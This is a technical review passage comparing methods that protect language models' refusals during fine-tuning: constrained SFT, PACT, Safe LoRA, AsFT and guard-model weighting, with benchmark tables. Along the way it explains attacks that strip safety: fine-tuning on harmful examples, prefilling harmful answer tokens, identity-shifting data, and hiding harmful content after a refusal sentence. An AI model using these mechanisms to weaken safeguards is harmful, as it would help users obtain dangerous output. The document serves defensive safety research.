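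The drop in GSM8K accuracy appeared in more than one run. The version of Llama-2 with recovery training scored 41.2% after standard SFT with warmup and 36.9% after constrained SFT with warmup, almost the same gap. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LookAhead Tuning*, repeated two of the tasks on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. On GSM8K, accuracy was 26.7% before fine-tuning, 42.9% after standard SFT and 35.6% after constrained SFT, so the constraint removed 45% of the gain. On Samsum it removed 10%. They were comparing the constrained loss with their own method. They don't mention warmup, but it made almost no difference to GSM8K accuracy in the original study.

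### What ROUGE-1 misses

The smallest losses are on SQL, where the score is also hardest to interpret. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, and common ROUGE software also drops punctuation, so a query for staff with `age > 30` gets full marks when the reference has `age < 30`. A correct query can also lose marks because its wording differs from the reference. For example, one query can find the oldest employee by sorting the table by age and taking the first row, while another looks up the maximum age and selects whoever has it. Both work if no two people share that age, but they have only about half their words in common.

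A gap of 0.6 points can therefore correspond to very different numbers of wrong queries. If every wrong query has one wrong word out of 15, a mean score of 99.1% means that 13.5% of the queries are wrong, and 98.5% means 22.5%. If wrong queries instead match only half of the reference, the shares are 1.8% and 3.0%. Running each query on a database and comparing the results would show how many are wrong, but SQL Create Context supplies only table definitions, so a tester would have to fill the tables first.

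ROUGE-1 also inflates the gain on SQL. A perfect ten-word query inside a chatty 120-word reply scores about 15%, which is close to Llama-2's score before fine-tuning. Much of the 84-point gain may come from learning to leave out the extra text, and the loss looks tiny when measured against such a large gain. Gemma started at 88.0%, which suggests it already answered mostly with bare queries.

The problem is milder for summaries. "Tom will drive Anna" and "Anna will drive Tom" contain the same words, so a summary that reverses who does what loses no points for word overlap. Llama-2 lost most on GSM8K, where accuracy depends on the final answer and is harder to achieve by accident.

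### Where the mathematics loss comes from

Llama-2 lost 4.2 points on GSM8K relative to standard SFT with warmup. The comparison of constraint strengths shows that about half of that loss came from the tighter constraint on the first five tokens, and the other half from the weak constraint on the whole answer. On Samsum, nearly all of the loss came from the tighter constraint on the first tokens.

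An example from Liu and colleagues suggests why mathematics is different. The problem is to find how long Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The GSM8K answer begins "In one hour, there are", repeats every calculation in special markup and puts a row of # signs before the final number. Llama-2's rewrite of the solution begins with Joy and her 8 pages and uses no markup. Tokens that are unlikely under the aligned model therefore appear throughout the training answer, and even a strength of 0.1 slows learning on them somewhat.

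The shorter training run may also explain the gap on GSM8K. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so three passes with 64 examples per step take about 350 steps. Samsum has about twice as many examples and takes about 700 steps. The constraint slows learning but doesn't prevent it, so a shorter run leaves more of the task unlearned. Training longer on GSM8K would show whether the gap closes, but the extra steps would also give any harmful examples in the data more opportunity to weaken the model's safety.

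Neither explanation accounts for Gemma, which was trained on the same problems as Llama-2 for the same number of passes, at a quarter of the learning rate, and lost no safety. Gemma's usual solutions may have been closer to the training answers, but nobody has compared the two models' gradient weights on GSM8K.

### Newer models

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* reports accuracy for four newer models, but only the clean AG News run shows accuracy after purely benign fine-tuning. In most of the runs, 10% of the training examples were harmful.

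| Model and task | Harmful examples | Before fine-tuning | Standard SFT | Constrained SFT | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 10% | 56.56 | 81.65 | 55.95 | all |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 10% | 87.16 | 95.87 | 92.32 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 10% | 83.20 | 89.90 | 89.30 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | none | 83.20 | 90.90 | 90.20 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 10% | 73.39 | 75.59 | 77.56 | none |
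| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10% | 42.76 | 46.40 | 43.67 | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 10% | 73.54 | 75.74 | 78.62 | none |

The GSM8K result for Qwen2.5-7B comes from the run that may have had a faulty set-up, so it is weak evidence of how much the method usually reduces performance. The 3.6-point loss on SST-2, a task where standard SFT gained 8.7 points, is more credible.

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B scored 2.0 and 2.9 points higher with the constraint than without it. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, and with roughly a thousand test problems, chance can move an accuracy near 75% by more than a point. If the advantage is real, it may be because these models already solved almost three quarters of the problems in their own style, and copying GSM8K's terse answers interfered with that. Standard SFT improved their scores by only about 2 points, so the constraint had little gain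 to reduce. The 75% figure for Llama-3.2-1B is unreliable because it represents a difference of only 2.7 points.

On AG News with 10% harmful examples, a plain KL penalty over the whole vocabulary reached 89.30%, the same accuracy as constrained SFT. At least on this task, there is no sign that constraining the opening tokens more than the rest preserves more utility than constraining all tokens moderately.

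Constrained SFT also slows training. For Llama-3.1-8B on AG News, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* reports 0.189 seconds per step, compared with 0.142 for standard SFT. That 34% increase is about what one extra forward pass should add. The whole run took 48% longer, and memory use rose from 18.7 to 21.9 gigabytes. The extra memory is much too small to hold a second copy of an 8-billion-weight model, which is consistent with computing the original model's outputs by switching off LoRA's added matrices.

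### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

In return, the customer should get a model that still refuses harmful requests. Qi and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning on each ordinary task.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Standard SFT | Constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Samsum | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-2, SQL | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
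| Llama-2, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemma, Samsum | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma, SQL | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The constrained loss preserves refusals much better than standard fine-tuning only for Llama-2 on Samsum and SQL, and warmup alone does nearly as well there. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, where the constrained loss lowers task performance most, hardly damaged Llama-2's refusals. None of the tasks did much damage to Gemma's refusals, and its results with and without the constrained loss differ by at most about four answers out of 330.

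The replication by Liu and colleagues supports this reading of warmup if they trained without it. After fine-tuning on Samsum, 30.9% of the standard model's answers to HEx-PHI received the top harm score, compared with 30.3% of the constrained model's. In the original study, the constrained run without warmup also scored almost the same as standard SFT.

The amount of damage to prevent also varies between studies. *SC-LoRA* (2025), which proposes a variant of LoRA, includes a run of ordinary full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Samsum. Its utility was 51.4%, almost the same as in Qi and colleagues' run, but its harmful rate was only 5.5%, compared with 23.4% in theirs. It made one pass through the data instead of three, but that can't be the main reason for the difference, because most of the damage in Qi and colleagues' run came in the first 10 steps. The judge was also different (DeepSeek-V3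 instead of GPT-4-Turbo), and the two teams may have used different learning-rate schedules.

Qwen2.5-7B was about equally safe after standard and constrained SFT on clean AG News data. Its attack success rate on HarmBench was 7.0% before fine-tuning, 8.0% after standard SFT and 7.5% after constrained SFT. On StrongREJECT, the corresponding rates were 1.6%, 1.3% and 2.2%. A customer using constrained SFT would have given up 0.7 points of accuracy for no visible gain in safety.

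Tests with ordinary harmful requests may understate the damage, however. Liu and colleagues also started each response with three tokens of a harmful answer. The original Llama-2 then gave a fully harmful answer to 9.7% of the requests. After standard SFT on GSM8K, the rate was 53.0%, compared with 3.3% without the supplied tokens. Constrained SFT reduced it only to 49.7%, and on Samsum it reduced the rate from 69.4% to 63.9%. The attacker supplies the tokens at three of the five positions that the loss protects, so safety depends mostly on the model's ability to return to refusing, which the weak constraint on later tokens does little to preserve. This matters for services that let users write the start of the model's response.

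Goel and colleagues attribute the conflict between safety and utility to losses that treat all data alike. When they trained five newer models on harmful examples alone, constrained SFT ended with an ASR of 4% to 14%, compared with 96% to 97% for standard SFT, so the constraint was clearly worth the drop in utility there. Their own loss tightens the constraint only when a batch looks harmful. An ordinary customer would avoid most of the drop in utility but would have less protection against weakening the model's safety by accident. Dialogue summaries look harmless, for example, but training on them without warmup weakened Llama-2's refusals, so a company that used an adaptive loss would still want warmup.

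### Which tasks should lose most

The formula suggests that a task's score falls when its answers open with tokens that are unlikely under the aligned model, especially at tokens 2 to 5, where the constraint is tightest. This is an inference, because no experiment has varied the opening while keeping the task the same, and the measured scores fit it only partly. SQL answers start nothing like Llama-2's usual affirmative openings, yet SQL's score fell least, perhaps because the aligned model assigns low probability only to the first keyword of a query.

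A custom format would be harder to learn if its opening stayed unfamiliar to the aligned model after the first token, as with a company's own field names in a structured record or an internal reference code at the start of each reply. Spelling out the format in the prompt should help, because the aligned model then already gives the opening a fair probability.

The constraint can also hurt tasks with very short answers. A sentiment label fits within the first five tokens, so the constraint covers everything the customer wants the model to learn. If the aligned model is confidently wrong about a review, the correct label starts with a very low probability, and its gradient shrinks as training begins to correct the mistake. This could explain the drop in performance on SST-2, but performance on AG News fell much less even though its labels are just as short.

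A custom persona may be the hardest customization to train with these losses. If a shop wants its assistant to introduce itself by name and greet every customer in the same words, its training data will have much the same form as the data in the identity-shifting attack. The results for that attack include only how often the model complied with harmful requests, so they don't show whether it still learned the new identity.

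The task scores from Qi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* don't cover persona, tone, long answers, software tool use, or abilities outside the trained task. They also don't cover needless refusals of harmless requests, which a loss that keeps a model's openings close to the aligned model's might preserve along with useful refusals. The GSM8K result gives some reason for concern about long answers, since half of the drop in score there came from the weak constraint on the full answer.

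The sampling settings may also hide some of the lost task performance. By default, Qi and colleagues sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up 60% of the probability. If the constraint leaves the task's first token at a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.99, their model still chooses it every time, but a product that samples from the full distribution would open in the old style in up to 40% of replies. That could be a serious failure for tool use. A tool call usually starts with a marker that signals the surrounding software to run it, and if the model writes a friendly sentence first, the software may not run the call.

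## Constraining refusal words instead of positions

PACT protects a chosen set of words wherever they occur in a response, instead of the first few positions. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, which proposes PACT, found a lower attack success rate (ASR) with it than with constrained SFT in every run that compares them. The choice of words seems to account for only a small part of that advantage, most of which appeared when the researchers also ran the reference model without the user's prompt.

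### Finding the words

PACT stands for preserving safety alignment via constrained tokens. It assumes that safety training works largely by raising the probability of a small set of vocabulary items, called safety tokens. To find them, the researchers took harmful questions from a collection called WildJailbreak and had the aligned model answer each one. The aligned model and its base model then predicted every token of these answers from the same preceding text. For a vocabulary item $v$ at position $t$, the difference between them is

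$$\Delta_t(v) = \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The score $d(v)$ is the average of this difference over all positions and questions. PACT keeps the 50 items with the highest scores. The researchers repeated the search for each model, and these were the top ten.

| Model | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | I, 'm, comma, or, Such, provide, can, cannot, but, assistant |
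| Gemma-2-9B | I, cannot, and, asterisk, your, is, purpose, helpful, fulfill, request |
| Llama-3.1-8B | can, I, 't, that, request, with, fulfill, is, the end-of-turn marker, assist |
| Llama-3.2-1B | I, can, 't, request, that, fulfill, assist, with, or, provide |

Many of these are recognisable pieces of a refusal, but "or", "and" and the comma are not specific to refusals. They can rank highly because the score averages over the whole answer. If safety training raises the probability of "I" from 0.20 to 0.95 at the first position of a 100-token answer and changes it nowhere else, "I" scores 0.0075. A comma that becomes one percentage point more likely at every position scores 0.01. The search also uses only harmful questions, so it can't separate refusal words from words that the aligned model is more likely to use in any answer. Gemma's asterisk, for example, may be on the list because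 Gemma often formats its answers with Markdown.

### Boosting and blocking the words

To test whether these tokens affect safety, the researchers changed their logits (the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities) while Qwen2.5-7B answered harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They either added 5 to the logits, which multiplies the odds of choosing one of these tokens by about 148, or set them to $-10^9$, which prevents the model from ever choosing them. They repeated both changes with 50 random tokens.

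| Change at every position | ASR, safety tokens | ASR, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Add 5 to the logits | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Block the tokens | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Boosting the safety tokens almost eliminated harmful answers. Blocking them had a much smaller effect, so the model could still avoid many harmful answers without any of the 50 tokens. The researchers conclude that the aligned model depends strongly on these tokens, but they probably tested the base model. The paper calls the tested model "Qwen2.5-7B", without the "Instruct" in the aligned version's name, and elsewhere reports an ASR of only 3.0% for the aligned version on JailbreakBench. If they did test the base model, the boosting result resembles Qi and colleagues' finding that a few words of refusal make a base model much safer, and the test doesn't show how much the aligned model depends on these tokens.

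The random tokens are also a weak control. Most tokens are very unlikely at any given position. A token with a probability of one in a million stays below one in five thousand after the boost, so the text hardly changes. Boosting "I", "can" and the comma by the same amount at every position changes the text a great deal and may garble it. A garbled answer isn't harmful, so it would lower the ASR just as a refusal would. Fifty equally common words unrelated to refusals would be a better comparison.

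The researchers also tracked the average probability of the safety tokens after harmful prompts while they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. It fell along with the model's safety score. This fits the theory, but any fine-tuning that replaces refusals with compliant answers will make refusal words less likely, whether or not that change causes the drop in safety.

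### The penalty

During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The penalty compares the reference model with the model being trained, but only on the set $S$ of 50 safety tokens. On the reference side, each token's probability is multiplied by its score and divided by the total:

$$q_t(v) = \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, d(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(u \mid x, y_{<t})\, d(u)}$$

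With $p_t$ as the trained model's distribution over the same 50 tokens and $T$ as the number of answer tokens, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in S} q_t(v) \log \frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ to 3. They found that values above 5 interfered with learning the task.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* describes $p_t$ as a distribution restricted to the safety tokens, without the extra weighting, but gives no formula for it. This wording suggests but does not establish that PACT renormalizes the trained model's probabilities, dividing each of the 50 by their total $P$ so that they add up to 1.

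PACT's model classified news with 89% accuracy, which supports this reading. Without renormalization, the penalty would also contain the term $-\log P$, which falls as the safety tokens gain probability. At a position where the training token is not a safety token, cross-entropy is at least $-\log(1-P)$. The sum $-\log(1-P) - 3\log P$ is smallest at $P = 0.75$, so training would push three quarters of the probability onto safety tokens even in answers to harmless questions. A model trained this way would probably not reach 89% accuracy.

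If PACT does renormalize, the penalty fixes the proportions among the safety tokens but not their total probability. Suppose the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.90 and "can" 0.03, and fine-tuning reduces these to 0.03 and 0.001. "I" is still 30 times as likely as "can", so the penalty for this pair has not changed, although their combined probability has fallen from 93% to about 3%. The lost probability could go to a harmful first word without any direct penalty.

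PACT can still slow the learning of harmful answers indirectly. Cross-entropy lowers the logit of each wrong token in proportion to the token's current probability, so in this example it pushes "I" down 30 times as hard as "can". This changes their relative probabilities, and the penalty counteracts the change. In the researchers' measurements, the mean logit of the safety tokens at the first four positions fell rapidly over five passes through the data under cross-entropy alone, but much less under PACT. PACT's penalty was also much larger on harmful examples than on task examples, and the model fitted the harmful answers less closely than without it.

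The weights $d(v)$ also shift the penalty's target away from the aligned model's own proportions. If the aligned model splits probability between two safety tokens 60 to 40, and the first has twice the score, the target is 75 to 25. The penalty is therefore above zero at the start of training, when the trained model is still identical to the aligned one. This target favours the highest-scoring tokens more than the aligned model does, which may be one reason some PACT models ended up with a lower ASR than the aligned model they started from.

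### A reference without the user's prompt

Harmful training examples make the aligned model's predictions a weaker reference for refusal. PACT computes the penalty at position 20 by giving the aligned model the harmful prompt and the first 19 tokens of the harmful answer. After that much compliant text, the aligned model may no longer give refusal words much probability, just as it often continues a harmful answer when an attacker supplies the opening. Keeping the fine-tuned model close to that prediction would then preserve little of its tendency to refuse.

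PACT therefore runs the aligned model a second time, without the user's prompt. This prompt-free reference receives only the header that marks the start of the assistant's response and the answer tokens so far. PACT mixes the two sets of logits:

$$z_t^{\text{mix}} = (1-c_t)\, z_t^{\text{full}} + c_t\, z_t^{\text{free}}$$

The penalty uses probabilities computed from the mixed logits in place of the aligned model's. Removing the prompt removes the harmful request but leaves any harmful tokens in the answer. At the first position there are no answer tokens, so the prompt-free reference makes the same prediction for every training example. The full-context reference should be strongest there, because it has the harmful request and no compliant text. The stated reason for the second reference therefore applies only partly, and only at later positions.

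The coefficient $c_t$ depends on how widely each model spreads its probability among the safety tokens. PACT counts the smallest number of safety tokens that together hold 90% of the probability within the set, and divides by 50. A low value $I$ means that a few tokens dominate, which the researchers interpret as confidence in a refusal. The coefficient is

$$c_t = \sigma\!\left(I_t^{\text{trained}} - I_t^{\text{free}}\right)$$

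Both values lie between 0.02 and 0.9, because at least one of the 50 tokens is always necessary and 45 are enough even if all 50 are equally likely. Their difference therefore lies between −0.88 and 0.88, and the sigmoid keeps $c_t$ between about 0.29 and 0.71.

This mechanism always uses a substantial share of both references at early positions, although the paper describes it as adaptive, keeping the full-context reference for benign examples and falling back on the prompt-free one for harmful examples. If the two models are equally concentrated, $c_t$ is 0.5. If the trained model needs 20 tokens to reach 90% and the prompt-free reference needs 2, $c_t$ is only 0.59. A constant 0.5 might work just as well, but the paper does not test one.

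PACT keeps $c_t$ at full strength for the first $N$ positions and then reduces it:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \begin{cases} c_t & t < N \\ c_t\, e^{-(t-N)/\tau} & t \ge N \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ sets how quickly the prompt-free reference fades. Late in a long answer, PACT still constrains the same 50 tokens with the same $\lambda$, but it relies almost entirely on the full-context reference.

### Results beside AsFT and Safe LoRA

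PACT's main rivals restrict how the weights change instead of which words become less likely. They start from the difference $V$ between the aligned and base models' weights in each layer, which Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, call the alignment matrix. Safe LoRA acts after fine-tuning. It projects the LoRA update $\Delta W$ onto the subspace that $V$ defines, using

$$C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

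Safe LoRA then measures the cosine similarity between each layer's update $\Delta W$ and its projection $C\Delta W$. If the similarity is below a threshold, it replaces the update with the projection. This requires no extra data or training. Hsu and colleagues also offer a faster version of the projection matrix, $VV^\top$ divided by the size of $V$, which takes about 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2.

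*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead acts during training, adding a penalty of $\lambda \lVert (I-C)\Delta W \rVert^2$ to the loss, where $I$ is the identity matrix, to discourage the part of the update outside the alignment direction. In the paper's measurements, Llama-2 stayed safe over a much longer distance when its weights moved along the alignment direction than when they moved in a harmful direction.

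*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* compares the three methods on the same long LoRA runs where constrained SFT lost much of its protection. The table gives task accuracy and HarmBench ASR in percent. Harmful examples make up 10% of the training data unless marked otherwise.

| Model and task | PACT, accuracy | PACT, ASR | AsFT, accuracy | AsFT, ASR | Safe LoRA, accuracy | Safe LoRA, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
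| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 80.89 | 29.5 | 80.50 | 48.0 | 73.69 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 92.78 | 20.5 | 95.41 | 93.5 | 92.64 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 89.10 | 13.5 | 89.10 | 70.5 | 91.10 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News, 5% harmful | 89.60 | 9.0 | 90.10 | 65.0 | 90.90 | 93.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News, none harmful | 88.60 | 6.0 | 91.30 | 9.0 | 89.20 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 75.82 | 0.0 | 78.09 | 95.0 | 72.86 | 9.0 |
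| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 44.20 | 4.0 | 43.59 | 7.0 | 39.88 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 79.76 | 14.5 | 73.62 | 87.0 | 78.70 | 57.0 |

PACT had the lowest HarmBench ASR in every row. Its advantage is large on SST-2 and AG News, where the other two methods failed to prevent most of the damage. The paper says that PACT brings Qwen2.5-7B to almost the same safety level as before fine-tuning, but this overstates the HarmBench result. The model's ASR was 7.0% before fine-tuning and 29.5% after fine-tuning on GSM8K with PACT, about four times as high.

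On the other test sets, a competing method sometimes matched or beat PACT. AsFT and PACT both scored 9.27% on StrongREJECT after Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on GSM8K. Safe LoRA did slightly better than PACT on StrongREJECT with Llama-3.1-8B (0.32% against 0.96%), and AsFT did slightly better on JailbreakBench with Llama-3.2-1B (1.0% against 2.5%). Each of these two gaps is only two or three answers.

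PACT's drawback is clearer in the accuracy results. On clean AG News data, it had the lowest accuracy of all the methods, 2.3 points below standard SFT, a loss of 30% of the gain from fine-tuning. It also lost about a third of the gain on SST-2. A company whose customers mostly bring harmless classification tasks would give up this accuracy for little visible benefit, because standard SFT on clean AG News hardly weakened refusals.

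PACT also held up under stronger attacks. With PACT, Qwen2.5-7B had HarmBench ASRs of 10.5% with 20% harmful data on AG News and 11.0% with 30%. When the researchers added persuasive jailbreak prompts to Llama-3.1-8B's AG News training data, the ASR was 95.5% after standard SFT and 1.5% with PACT. PACT's ASR rose to 5.5% when they put the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you." in front of this harmful material. This last attack could be a problem for a loss that protects only the opening, since the harmful content comes after a refusal, but the paper doesn't test constrained SFT on it.

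An appendix adds results for three other defences on Llama-3.1-8B with AG News. One of them, SafeGrad, had nearly the same accuracy as PACT (87.2% against 87.8%), with a higher ASR on HarmBench (9.0% against 1.0%) but a lower one on StrongREJECT (1.3% against 2.6%). Adding 500 safe examples to the training data, a much simpler remedy, gave an accuracy of 90.8% but left the HarmBench ASR at 84.5%.

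PACT uses more compute than constrained SFT because it runs the reference model twice per step. For Llama-3.1-8B, a PACT step took 0.227 seconds, 60% longer than a standard SFT step, and memory use rose from 18.7 to 34.0 gigabytes.

### How fair the comparison is

AsFT and Safe LoRA performed much better in Yang and colleagues' own experiments than in the PACT paper. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on AG News with 10% harmful data, the model gave unsafe answers to 6.0% of harmful requests with AsFT and 8.4% with Safe LoRA. In the PACT paper's GSM8K run with the same model, the HarmBench ASRs were 87.0% with AsFT and 57.0% with Safe LoRA.

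The attack was milder in their experiments. Training on 1,000 examples for 10 passes with a batch size of 8 takes 1,250 steps, compared with 7,500 in the PACT runs. After standard SFT, 32.0% of Gemma-2-9B's answers were unsafe, compared with 86.0% in the PACT paper. The task, harmful examples and test requests also differed. Both sets of results could therefore be correct, and the two weight-based defences may fail only in longer training.

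A poorly chosen threshold could also explain Safe LoRA's result. Hsu and colleagues found that Safe LoRA worked well when it projected about 11% of layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat but up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the threshold has to suit the model. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 for its Safe LoRA baseline on Llama and Qwen models. The PACT paper doesn't report the threshold it used. Safe LoRA's HarmBench ASR on SST-2 and AG News was 95.0%, the same as standard SFT's, as expected if the threshold was so low that almost no layers were projected.

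AsFT's result on Llama-3.1-8B is also suspicious. Its HarmBench ASR was 95.0%, higher than the 87.0% of standard SFT with no defence. A badly chosen penalty strength could make AsFT useless, but it is less obvious why it would raise the ASR above that of standard SFT. Chance may have contributed.

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of PACT, so the size of its lead is less certain than its low ASRs in the researchers' own runs.

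### Which part does the work

The researchers added PACT's components one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B, using AG News with 10% harmful examples. Each row keeps everything from the rows above it, except that the second row replaces the whole vocabulary with the 50 safety tokens. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Accuracy | StrongREJECT ASR | JailbreakBench ASR | HarmBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
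| KL penalty on the whole vocabulary | 89.3 | 36.7 | 35.0 | 73.0 |
| Safety tokens only | 88.5 | 25.9 | 28.0 | 69.0 |
| Weights added | 89.2 | 18.9 | 23.5 | 51.5 |
| Prompt-free reference added | 88.7 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Position decay added | 89.1 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

On HarmBench, restricting the penalty to safety tokens lowered the ASR by 4 points, and weighting the tokens lowered it by another 17.5. The prompt-free reference then lowered it by a further 41 points, about two thirds of the total improvement. It also had the largest effect on the other two test sets, although on StrongREJECT its effect was only slightly larger than that of restricting the penalty to safety tokens (12.1 points against 10.9).

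Without the prompt-free reference, PACT did worse on HarmBench than constrained SFT, which had an ASR of 45.5% in the same setting. It also did slightly worse on the other two test sets. Constraining words instead of positions therefore does not by itself explain PACT's lead.

The ablation doesn't test a whole-vocabulary penalty with the prompt-free reference, because the paper adds that reference only after restricting and weighting the tokens. If such a penalty also reached an ASR of around 10%, PACT would not need to identify safety tokens at all. The number of tokens hardly seems to matter. The researchers got their best results with 50, but safety remained fairly stable up to 1,600, a set that must include many words unrelated to refusal.

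It is unclear why the prompt-free reference helps so much, since any harmful answer tokens remain in its input. Its first prediction may act as a fixed target, so that every training example, harmful or not, pushes the model toward the same preference among safety tokens. Over thousands of steps, this preference could carry over to unseen requests. It might also make the model refuse harmless requests more often, which the paper does not measure.

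Position decay slightly raised the ASR on HarmBench and JailbreakBench and lowered it on StrongREJECT. The researchers say it balances safety and utility better, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. AG News is a poor test of position decay because its answers are topic labels of a few tokens, so changing the reference at later positions affects almost only the harmful examples. A task with long answers would show whether the decay preserves utility.

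This last step also doesn't test whether the opening tokens matter more than the rest, because PACT constrains later positions in either case. Varying $N$ is more informative. The ASR fell as the researchers increased $N$ from zero, then stayed about the same between 8 and 128. Most of the benefit of the prompt-free reference thus seems to come from using it on roughly the first eight tokens, which matches the length of a typical refusal prefix. Position therefore still matters, even though the method selects its targets by word.

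### Three refusal words, or random ones

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, tested a simpler method that protects words at every position. They chose "I", "cannot" and "can't" by looking at common refusals, with no comparison to a base model. To the ordinary loss they add the squared change in the logits of these tokens, averaged over positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k} \left(\ell_{t,k}^{\text{aligned}} - \ell_{t,k}^{\text{trained}}\right)^2$$

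Here $\ell_{t,k}$ is the logit of protected token $k$ at position $t$. Neither this loss nor PACT holds the tokens' probabilities constant. If the logit of "I" stays the same while the logit of a harmful first word rises by 10, "I" becomes very unlikely.

Protecting a single token still greatly reduced harmful answers. Bach and Tran fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on the same 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used. A safety classifier flagged 62.3% of the model's answers to harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and none when the loss protected either "I" or "cannot". For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate was 12.7% before fine-tuning and 47.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. It was 13.5% with "I" protected, 7.7% with "cannot" and 4.0% with both.

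The loss also worked on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 ordinary instructions. After Llama-2 was trained on Alpaca with rank-16 LoRA, its harmful-response rate was 23.7%, and protecting "I" reduced this to 2.9%. In a related comparison, held-out loss on Alpaca rose only from 0.79 to between 0.80 and 0.81, so the model learned the data almost as well. However, the researchers generally used a larger $\lambda$ for high-risk datasets than for benign ones. A company that doesn't know whether a customer's data are harmful would have to use one value for both.

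When Bach and Tran instead protected random tokens while fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2 was also safer than with ordinary LoRA. They suggest that preserving any information from the original model may help, but say the mechanism is uncertain. One plausible mechanism is that a model computes all its logits from the same internal state, so holding a few of them in place limits how far that state can move. The protected words would then help mainly by limiting change across the whole network.

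The finding may not hold for harmful fine-tuning, because it comes from harmless data, where making early updates smaller can already prevent most of the damage. It still weakens the case for choosing safety tokens, because PACT's test with random tokens changed the logits only during text generation, not during training. Training PACT with 50 random tokens, and separately with 50 common words unrelated to refusal, would show how much its protection depends on the words it selects.

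## Weighting by a guard model, and rewriting the training examples

Constrained SFT fixes which positions to protect before training starts, and PACT fixes which words. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead bases the choice on the content of each training answer. In its method, dynamic safety shaping, a guard model (a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe) reads the answer piece by piece, and the model being fine-tuned learns little from the pieces that look unsafe.

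LookAhead Tuning, by Liu and colleagues, edits the training examples rather than the loss. The edits make the first answer tokens likely before training starts, so training should change their probabilities less.

### The STAR score

The usual way to use a guard model is as a filter that keeps or discards whole examples. Peng and colleagues also run it on unfinished answers. The guard receives the prompt and the first $t$ tokens of the answer, and the trainer reads its logits for the words "safe" and "unsafe". The Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response (STAR) score is

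$$\mathrm{STAR}_t = \sigma\!\left(\ell_t^{\text{safe}} - \ell_t^{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

The score is 0.5 when the two logits are equal, 0.95 when "safe" leads by 3 and 0.05 when it trails by 3.

Peng and colleagues interpret the score as the chance that the answer will stay safe if it continues. Strictly, the score rates the text so far, since the method doesn't train the guard to predict what comes next. This distinction hardly matters for plainly harmful examples. On PureBad, a set of harmful examples from the 2023 work of Qi, Zeng and colleagues, the average score was near zero throughout the answer. The guard also reads the harmful request, so it can give a compliant opening a low score before any instructions appear. The method therefore protects the opening tokens of such answers without a rule about position. On GSM8K, the average score stayed near 1.

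### The loss and its KL term

Computing a score at every token is slow, so Peng and colleagues divide each answer into chunks of five tokens and give all tokens in a chunk the score $s_k$ from the chunk's end. The loss for one answer is

$$\sum_k \sum_{t \in \text{chunk } k} \Big[ -s_k \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + (1-s_k)\, \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{aligned}}) \Big]$$

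with the divergence measured at position $t$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. A chunk that scores 1 trains exactly as in standard SFT. In a chunk that scores 0, only the KL penalty remains.

At the first training step, the model is identical to the aligned model, so the KL penalty and its gradient are both zero. A chunk with a score near 0 therefore has almost no effect at first. If training on other text later changes the model's predictions on that chunk, the penalty pulls them back toward the aligned model's. Constrained SFT, in contrast, affects the model from the first step and doesn't pull changed predictions back.

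The KL term also gives each position a resting point. Suppose the aligned model gives a training token a probability of $p_0$. If the position could change independently of all others, the token's probability $p$ would settle where

$$\frac{s_k}{p} = \lambda (1-s_k)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]$$

Constrained SFT has no such resting point.

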